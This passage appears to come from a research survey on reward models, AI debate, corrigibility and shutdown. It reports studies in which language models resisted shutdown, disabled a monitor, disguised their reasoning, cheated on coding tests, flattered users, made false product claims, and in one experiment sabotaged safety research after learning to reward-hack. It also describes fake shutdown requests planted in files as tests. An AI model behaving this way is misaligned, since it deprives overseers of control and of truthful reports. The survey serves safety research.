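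A stronger judge also seems to help. In the other team's experiment, the more capable judge deteriorated more slowly, and in Google DeepMind's, the weakened judge was less robust than the normal one. The stronger judge delayed the deterioration in both cases, but neither experiment shows that a strong enough judge would be safe indefinitely.

The difficulty of the problems is harder to assess. Google DeepMind's team says the other policy could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Easy problems may also teach the critic to mislead the judge. If 95% of solutions are right, the critic can win only 5% of its debates honestly, and almost all further reward has to come from misleading the judge. The share it can win honestly rises to 30% if only 70% of solutions are right.

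Hard problems give the proposer the same incentive. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), policies trained against fixed judges without debate exploited the judges only on hard problems, where a trick may be the only answer in a group to earn any reward. Difficulty may therefore have opposite effects on the two debaters' incentives, and the best problems for debate training may be those that the proposer gets right only some of the time.

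### Fixed judges and unmeasured honesty

None of the judges in these debate experiments learned from debate transcripts, so the results show only what debate can do for a fixed judge. A reward model trained on transcripts might resist a bullying critic better, because its training data would include many debates that such critics lost. It might also learn to favor whatever style of critique usually won in that data, which would give a critic a new weakness to exploit. Arnesen and colleagues did use a trained judge, but they used it to train debaters that defended assigned answers.

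The experiments also measured the correctness of final answers, not the proposer's honesty. Errors are easy to count in mathematics, but few mathematical tasks resemble the refund email, where the question is what information the system had and whether it disclosed it.

Google DeepMind's team sees the main purpose of debate as providing a more accurate reward, not training on honesty datasets. It hopes this reward will stop policies from learning that cheating is rewarded, and so prevent wider misbehaviour. That depends on both debaters trying to win. Two copies of a model that already had aims of its own could cooperate to fool the judge, so the team expects debate to work only if training begins before a model is inclined to do that.

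## Can a reward signal teach an AI system to accept correction?

A reward model trained on shutdowns can learn which plans people dislike, but that doesn't give an AI system a reason to allow the next shutdown. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks loses reward when someone stops it, so it may earn more reward by making itself hard to stop.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would gain by leaving its off switch alone. In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

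- It can act at once and bypass the person.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or press the switch.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once earns $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. A perfect overseer would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting earns $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ on average. The extra 4 points come from the overseer's knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

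Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, waiting earns

$$0.6\,(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4\,e \times 10 = 6 - 10e.$$

At an error rate of 10%, the expected value of waiting is 5. At 40% it is 2, the same as acting at once, and above 40% the robot does better by bypassing the overseer. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$ (at least one half), waiting beats acting by $10\,(1 - p - e)$. The robot therefore gains by waiting only if the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95% confident gains only if the overseer errs less than 5% of the time.

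This isn't always a flaw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Their model of human error is also more favorable to human judgment than a fixed error rate, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

### An agent that is sure of its reward

If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting earns 10 and waiting earns $10\,(1-e)$, where $e$ is the chance that the overseer shuts it down by mistake. The robot can't learn anything from the overseer, so waiting is worse whenever $e$ is above zero.

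*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) extends this objection to any capable agent that treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect oversight to correct its errors. For such an agent, a possible override is only a disadvantage. Clark argues that even an agent with the correct goal of human welfare might still have an incentive to avoid oversight, because it could manipulate the few people who control the override without doing much harm to the population as a whole. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute whether real AI systems hold goals in this way.

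The objection matters for reward models because ordinary reinforcement learning treats the score as the goal, not as a guess about the goal. Showing the policy how uncertain the reward model is might help, but that uncertainty would shrink as developers collected more corrections. The reward model can still be confident and wrong about a situation missing from its data, which is when people would most need to step in.

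The game also assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the person, but getting it to want that is the hard part of the problem. Several researchers have therefore tried to reward deference more directly.

### Five scores instead of one

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a person's decision, −1 for acting without one or for the system switching itself off.
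2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the system says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals would be.
5. Task: ordinary usefulness, within a fixed range.

The system maximises a weighted total, with weights chosen so that doing well on the task can't make up for disobedience. Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. Acting without permission loses 20 points on deference. It can gain at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on low impact and 2 on the task, and nothing on switch access, where waiting already earns the best possible score. These gains add up to only 19, so acting without permission always lowers the total. An ordinary reward model can't guarantee this, because it blends everything into one learned score in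 which a very useful result might outweigh disobedience.

Nayebi proves that the best policy under these scores waits for permission, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. If the scores are learned, the proof for a single decision bounds the chance of a failure:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{score}}).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the policy falls short of the best one, $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ is the largest error in the learned total for any possible course of events, and $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, $C$ is at least 1.5, so a scoring error of 0.2 points in one unusual case would push the bound above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. Wider gaps would help, but reward hacking is a search for such cases. Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty is collecting data that covers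 enough situations.

Nayebi also proves that deference and benefit to people are independent. A system that always waits for permission can still do harm if its overseer approves harmful actions, so the proof that people benefit assumes an overseer who reliably stops such actions.

### Scoring actions as if nobody could interrupt

Rewarding deference can backfire. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) imagines an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. One tile on the way sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables such requests. An agent that cares only about the target will refuse the requests. If the developer bans refusals, the agent detours to press the button. If the developer rewards accepting requests, the agent keeps returning to the tile to trigger more of them.

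Hudson's remedy is to let the agent refuse any update at no cost, where an update means a shutdown or a change of goal, and then to score each action as if it had refused:

$$R(\text{action, choice}) = Q(\text{action, refuse}) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{choice} = \text{accept}].$$

$Q$ is the total future reward that the agent predicts under its original goal, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting. The numbers below are invented, with $\delta = 0.1$:

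| Plan | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |

The detour no longer helps the agent, because the score already assumes that no request can stop it. Triggering extra requests doesn't help either, because the agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives. The agent also maximises only its immediate score, so it loses nothing if someone changes its goal later.

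Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal, and that performance doesn't suffer as long as nobody requests an update. The proof assumes that results depend on the agent's actions, not its goal. Blocking an update by other means must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or the agent has no reason to avoid doing so. An extension covers agents that create other agents, but the developer must know in advance which actions would create one that resists correction.

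In a version of the grid test, the transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while agents trained by four other methods almost never did. In a second test, where an agent picked fruit and could receive a new goal, a large reward for accepting updates did about as well.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, but described the transformed goal in the prompt rather than training them on it. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told to pass the tests and shown how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The transformed goal made them accept being caught, which is useful to an overseer, but they still cheated on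 92% of the tasks.

### Deference as the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training a model with the single aim of helping a designated person understand, guide and correct it. They argue that any other goal gives a system something to protect from correction.

Potham and Harms illustrate the aim with short stories labelled true or false. In one, an agent notices an open fridge, closes it because spoiled food can't be restored, and tells the person in case they had left it open on purpose. That counts as corrigible. In another, the person asks the agent to throw away the food in the pantry, and it gives the usable cans to a food bank. That doesn't count, because the agent was pursuing some other aim. Refusing to write a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust doesn't count either. A system like this would be only as good as the person in charge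 of it, so they also call for certified overseers, audits and technical limits on some harmful actions.

Their paper is a research plan. It suggests training models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters through fine-tuning on examples like these, reinforcement learning with a formal measure of corrigibility, and preference learning. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in October 2025, essentially no experiments had followed.

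The three designs differ in how much use they could make of correction logs:

| Design | Training data needed | What a correction log could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's five scores | Labels for deference, switch access, truth, side effects and task success | Labels for deference; audits could add labels for truth |
| Hudson's transformation | Outcomes of runs that no update cut short | Very little, because a correction usually ends the run whose outcome the agent needs to predict |
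| Potham and Harms's single aim | Examples of systems inviting, accepting and refusing correction | Accepted corrections, but few refusals and fewer invitations |

An ordinary correction log records what the person changed but not how the system responded, so developers would have to record the response too. They would also need to reward more than agreement, since a reward model that scores agreement highly may also reward flattery.

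### The nearest training experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on a log of accepted and refused corrections. In the closest work, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained models to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, hoping that such agents won't give anything up to avoid being shut down.

Their reward makes a choice less valuable the more often the agent has already made it. The agent faces the same situation many times and can choose, for example, a short or a long run. On attempt $i$, collecting something worth $c$ earns

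$$\lambda^{\,n - (i-1)/k} \times \frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, $n$ is how often the agent has already chosen that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run in all of its first four attempts. On the fifth, doing its best in another long run earns 0.81, and doing its best in a short one earns 1.23. The most rewarding policy mixes the two lengths evenly and performs as well as possible in each.

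The team fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on 2,048 invented prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long run. On new tasks, Qwen3's probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and it still avoided the bad options.

A harder test measured whether the models would accept a worse result, whether the shutdown came early or late, to make an early shutdown less likely. The training prompts had contained nothing like this. According to the newer online version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, training reduced the average probability of influencing the shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For both models, the share of prompts on which influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to less than 1%.

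This is encouraging evidence that a reward signal can change how a model treats its own shutdown in a new kind of situation. But the models picked from labelled options rather than working as agents, and a 30% chance of interfering would be far too high in practice. Llama also became reluctant to influence the shutdown when doing so would have improved the result at every length. Indifference to shutdown also differs from accepting correction, because an indifferent system has no particular reason to obey an instruction to change its work.

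Researchers disagree about how much the method reduces performance. Cullen and colleagues also trained agents in grid worlds, where the new reward made agents 11% to 18% more "useful" on unfamiliar grids than an ordinary reward did. But they measured usefulness by comparing each run only with other runs of the same length, which leaves out any points lost by shutting down earlier. In one of their example grids, the best short run collects 2 points and the best long run 4, so a fully indifferent agent averages 3 while one that always delays its shutdown gets 4. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the problem tend to reduce performance substantially, and that developers need better evidence of the danger before they accept the loss.

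### Do current models stop when told to?

In the best-known shutdown test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

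Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and points out that nothing harmful depended on the task. That seems fair, although a model that needs an instruction repeated in stronger words isn't reliably deferential.

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, described a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test:

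1. Take a record of a task, such as a coding agent's messages and the results of its commands.
2. Cut it off at a chosen point and insert a shutdown request.
3. Give the model everything up to that point, and see whether it stops, postpones, refuses or carries on working.

The model can also ask for a signature check to find out whether its authorised operator sent the request. The team tested seven models on 50 records from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points, making 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to software projects), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents).

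In a smaller experiment, the team removed the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the model would read, where the right response is to carry on. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
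| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models could not check the source of a request to stop, those that obeyed real requests most readily were also the easiest to stop with a fake one. Gemini's low rate of non-compliance therefore seems to reflect a tendency to stop whenever it reads an instruction to stop, more than deference to authorised people. Fable 5's 23% rate may mostly reflect caution, since it always complied when it could check the source.

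Doubt about the source doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. This figure is slightly too high because in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action. Some models prioritized finishing or submitting their work over stopping. When Kimi received an order to stop with a warning that it was running out of budget, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

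In most cases of non-compliance on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without saying it was refusing. A log of explicit refusals would omit these cases, and a reward model trained on that log would fail to detect them.

The tests can't detect a system that persuades its operator never to send a request. They also cover only goals that someone gave the model in the conversation, not any it might have acquired in training. On the other hand, the models may not easily have recognised the SWE-chat tests as tests. Two AI judges gave those transcripts an average 79% probability of being evaluations, about the same as the 81% they gave transcripts of real use.

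Biyani and colleagues built the method for evaluation, but it could also generate thousands of training examples from ordinary work records, which would be useful because real shutdowns are rare. The results suggest that the examples should include fake requests as well as genuine ones, because a reward model that saw only genuine requests could learn to favour stopping on anyone's orders. Developers would also need to keep some kinds of request out of the training data to test whether the training generalised to them.

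### Is trained deference self-reinforcing or shallow?

Training will probably produce imperfect deference at first, so it matters whether the imperfections shrink or grow. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Paul Christiano's argument that they could shrink. Agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences, so an agent with a distorted goal tends to pass on the distortion. But a corrigible agent would want its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even if it didn't fully share them itself, so each generation could correct the errors of the last. Potham and Harms similarly suggest that a single model might try to become better at helping people correct it.

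Jeremy Gillen's December 2025 essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes the supposed basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find a problem, understand it and design a fix. Corrigibility keeps the system from interfering with that process. If that is all it does, progress depends on whether people can find and understand the faults. That could be difficult because overseers see what a system does but not why, so a reward for deference may also reinforce a system that complies for some other reason. A major redesign between generations could also undo earlier progress.

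In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms considers a focus on corrigibility the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it. Gillen doubts that this focus would lead to better behaviour on an early attempt. Much therefore depends on how close the first attempt would come to real corrigibility.

A formal argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) supports the view that trained deference could be shallow. The paper considers an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training and then meets a new situation. Suppose the agent can either shut down, which counts once, or keep returning to another state, which counts five times in total. If its goal gives shutdown a value of 10 and the other state a value of 1, shutting down scores 10 and continuing scores 5. If the values are swapped, shutting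 down scores 1 and continuing scores 50. Every goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart like this that favours continuing, but some goals that favour continuing have no counterpart that favours shutdown. With values of 3 and 1, for example, continuing scores higher whichever state gets the 3. More of the possible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, even though all of them fit the training data equally well.

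The argument assumes that nothing in training is relevant to the states the agent can reach from the new situation, which is a strong assumption for a language model that may have seen many related cases. The argument also counts possible goals without showing which ones training tends to produce. Thorstad similarly objects to the broader claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive, because an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. A dog may drop something from its mouth when asked, even though it would rather eat it. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to finish its task unless someone tells it to stop.

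The experiments so far don't clearly support either view. Cullen and colleagues' training carried over to an unfamiliar kind of choice, which a shallow habit shouldn't do, but it only about halved the average probability of interference. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Qwen failed to comply with 0.9% of requests on one benchmark, 11.7% on another and 18.2% of direct requests to stop in the developers' sessions. That variation suggests deference in some current models depends heavily on the setting. When GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 could check signatures, they failed to comply with at most 0.3% of requests in each of the three sets. None of these experiments let a model influence its own retraining or help build its successor, so they don't test the claim that deference reinforces itself.

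## What might a reward model learn instead of honesty and deference?

The manager's correction of the refund email fits at least three rules: tell the truth, say what the manager believes, and avoid errors the manager will notice. The manager knew the right date and read the email carefully, so all three rules favour the edited version. A reward model trained on thousands of similar records could learn any of these rules and still do well on new records of the same kind.

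The rules diverge when the manager is mistaken or isn't paying attention. In this table, Friday is the right date, and each cell gives the date that the rule favours:

| Situation | Tell the truth | Say what the manager believes | Avoid errors the manager will notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager knows it is Friday and reads carefully | Friday | Friday | Friday |
| Manager wrongly believes it is Monday and reads carefully | Friday | Monday | Monday |
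| Manager knows it is Friday but only skims the email | Friday | Friday | Either |

A developer can turn such cases into a test by giving the reward model the ledger, the manager's opinion and two versions of the email with different dates. If changing only the manager's opinion changes which version scores higher, the reward model isn't scoring on accuracy alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, recommends similar checks, including varying the user's position, using questions with known answers, and measuring agreement and correctness separately.

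A reward model could also learn a different rule instead of deference. A log of genuine shutdowns is consistent with "stop when an authorised person asks", but also with "stop when any text contains a request to stop" and "stop when someone is watching". Biyani and colleagues' fake requests can expose a system that obeys any text. To find one that obeys only under supervision, a developer would need cases in which the system has evidence that nobody will check.

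### Errors that reviewers don't notice

An invented example shows how missed errors can teach the wrong rule. Half of all answers are false. Reviewers approve every true answer, and they catch 90% of the errors in plainly worded answers but only 20% of those in confident ones. Their approval rates are

$$\text{plain: } 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 55\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{confident: } 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 90\%.$$

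A reward model that can't check the facts will learn to favour confidence. Suppose its scores are the log-odds of approval, and confident answers score 2 points higher than plain ones. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, a policy that starts with equal numbers of plain and confident answers will end up giving confident answers 88% of the time. The approval rate rises from 73% to 86%, but half of the answers are still false.

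More reviews of the same kind wouldn't help, because reviewers would keep missing the same errors. If experts relabelled a random fifth of the confident answers, approval of confident answers would fall only to 82%. A reward model that could check some facts would do better, but it might still learn that false answers get more reward when they sound confident.

People seem to have a weakness for assertive, long or flattering answers. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers of this kind.

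### Do models learn to make wrong answers convincing?

Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiments seemed to show a policy exploiting such weaknesses. They compared how often people approved wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning:

| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions; reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions; reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
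| Programming; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human reviewers wrote.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with the original study's set-up. The reward models never saw the stories that the reading questions were about, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right. The policy saw only a short opening extract. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

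Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and made other changes, including switching to a newer Llama model. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

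The 2024 figures are therefore better evidence about scorers without access to the facts than about RLHF in general. They are still relevant to oversight records, because a log that keeps the manager's edit but not the ledger would put a reward model in much the same position.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by controlling what the assistant knew. In its simulated shop, customers could see only prices, while the assistant could also see some or all of the products' features. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, and compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

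When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed otherwise in 67.9% of answers, up from 11.8%. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it in 84.5% of answers, up from 20.9%, and admitted that the answer was unknown in only 9.7%, down from 62.3%.

The model's estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims. To measure the difference, Liang and colleagues calculated

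$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement and whether it asserts the statement. The index is near 1 if the model's claims have little to do with its estimates. It is near 0 if the model reliably reports its estimates, but also if it reliably asserts the opposite, so the sign of $r$ is needed to distinguish honesty from consistent lying.

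This is stronger evidence that a reward can teach dishonesty, because the model often had access to the facts. But the model was rewarded for satisfying customers who couldn't check its claims. Careful reviewers with the product information would probably have penalised many of those claims.

### Flattery

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when they are wrong. *PARROT* (2025), a sycophancy benchmark, describes an earlier analysis of about 15,000 comparisons, in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%.

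*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested public reward models for the same tendency. The researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions.

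They then applied best-of-$n$ selection to another model's answers. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The effect of optimisation on sycophancy therefore depends on what the reward model has learned about each kind of question.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why. Let $p$ be the starting probability of agreeing with a false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over correcting ones. After training, the probability of agreeing is

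$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

If $p = 0.3$ and agreeing answers always score 1 point higher, this probability is 54% with $\beta = 1$ and 76% with $\beta = 0.5$.

A higher average score for corrections doesn't always prevent this. Suppose corrections always score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and 8 in the other. Corrections score far higher on average, but with $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is about 31 and $m_0$ is only 2.7, so training would favour the rare flattering answer that scores 8.

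Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to pairs in which one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answers, because people may prefer answers that match their misconceptions. If they are right, workplace corrections may be especially prone to the bias, since the person who gives an instruction often checks the result.

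Preference data as a whole contains less flattery than these results might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers endorsed users' claims in three datasets. On 299 test examples, the grader agreed with the majority of human labellers 92% of the time. In this table, a positive number means that preferred answers were more often the more agreeable ones. It is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points:

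| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, much of the preference for agreement was deserved because the user was right. But a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, including when the user is wrong.

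The 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena is concerning. It fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since Chatbot Arena users rate answers to their own questions, but it is only weak support because the datasets differ in many other ways.

AI judges can make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against judges instructed to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained against judges instructed to play down those values. The team had looked for values likely to make a judge reward flattery. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

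### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

A model can do well on data like its training data even if it has learned the wrong rule. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. As in the earlier weak-to-strong experiments, they trained a large model on a small model's labels, using one dataset at a time. They then tested the large model on the other datasets in the same category without further training.

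These are the accuracies of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 preferences, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model and labels | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, original labels | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Large model, small model's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |

The large model did better than its supervisor on all three datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful it was barely better than guessing. A large model trained on that dataset's own labels scored 72.6% there.

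Across all experiments, large models trained on a small model's labels scored 1.01 points lower on familiar data than large models trained on the original labels. On unfamiliar datasets, they scored 6.37 points lower than models trained on those datasets' own labels. Of that gap, 5.22 points would have remained even with the original training labels, so the small model's labels were a minor cause.

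Some of the loss may reflect differences in what the two groups of annotators wanted, rather than a failure. Preferred answers averaged 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The study changes the questions, answer style and labelling standards together, so it can't isolate the cause. It also doesn't measure honesty. But it gives developers a good reason to test a reward model on kinds of record that they kept out of training.

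Le and colleagues also tested a remedy called ANCHOR, which penalises changes to the model's internal representations during training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2}{d},$$

where $h$ is the model's representation of a piece of the answer, $h_0$ is the original model's representation of the same piece, and $d$ is the number of values in each. The penalty averages over the pieces of each answer and adds the results for the two answers in a pair. The idea is to preserve general knowledge that training on one dataset might otherwise overwrite.

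In the example above, ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to about 61%. On average, it reduced the gap on unfamiliar data from 6.37 to 5.45 points, a useful but modest improvement. It didn't always help. A large Qwen model trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% scored by the small model that supervised it.

### Can reward hacking spread to other misbehaviour?

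A policy that learns to exploit its reward in one task may start to misbehave in others. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks, then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept their training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later post on the same question, reports that preventing the cheating, training on varied safety examples and inoculation prompting reduced this spread.

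In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that using an exploit is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but they hope it won't associate cheating with misbehaviour in general.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour, and the benefit of inoculation prompting, in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told the model about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. They measured misbehaviour in conversations and in two staged scenarios, one of which let the model frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that learned to cheat misbehaved more, but those given inoculation prompts behaved about as well as models that never cheated.

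The pair also tried to teach the same lesson before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Evidently, a model's stated attitude to reward hacking does not reliably predict how further training will affect it.

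Other results are weaker. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding. Misbehaviour was low on every test except the one about framing a colleague. Average misbehaviour was highest with a prompt that encouraged cheating, which appears to contradict Anthropic's result, but Golechha and colleagues acknowledged that the wide error bars made this hard to interpret.

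*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the paper's main test, though an internal feature associated with toxic personas became more active. Together, these results suggest that misalignment can spread beyond reward hacking in some settings, but how much it spreads depends heavily on the model, the training and the test.

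A little bad data may be enough to start the cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that models could learn to cheat when cheating appeared in only 1% of their fine-tuning examples. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning made the cheating more common and extended it to other kinds of task.

Training models on written rules first didn't prevent cheating either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the rules included never gaming an evaluation. The models still learned to cheat when reinforcement learning rewarded it, even when the team continued to reward following the rules. But they cheated less than the original model on one set of tasks that didn't resemble the training environments.

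The spread is also hard to test for. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it, so good results on ordinary questions are only partly reassuring.

These experiments mostly concern deliberate tricks in programming tasks. They don't show that a policy that learns to flatter people or sound confident will become broadly misaligned. But if exploiting one kind of reward error can affect behaviour elsewhere, developers have more reason to fix errors that seem minor.

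### Modelling what the overseer believes

One proposed remedy is to interpret feedback in light of what the overseer thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If a developer knew that these evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, the developer could treat their approval as evidence that they valued grasping, and reward real grasps.

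In the proposed model, a behaviour's true value is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by the feature's value to the overseer. The overseer's feedback applies the same values to the features the overseer believes are present.

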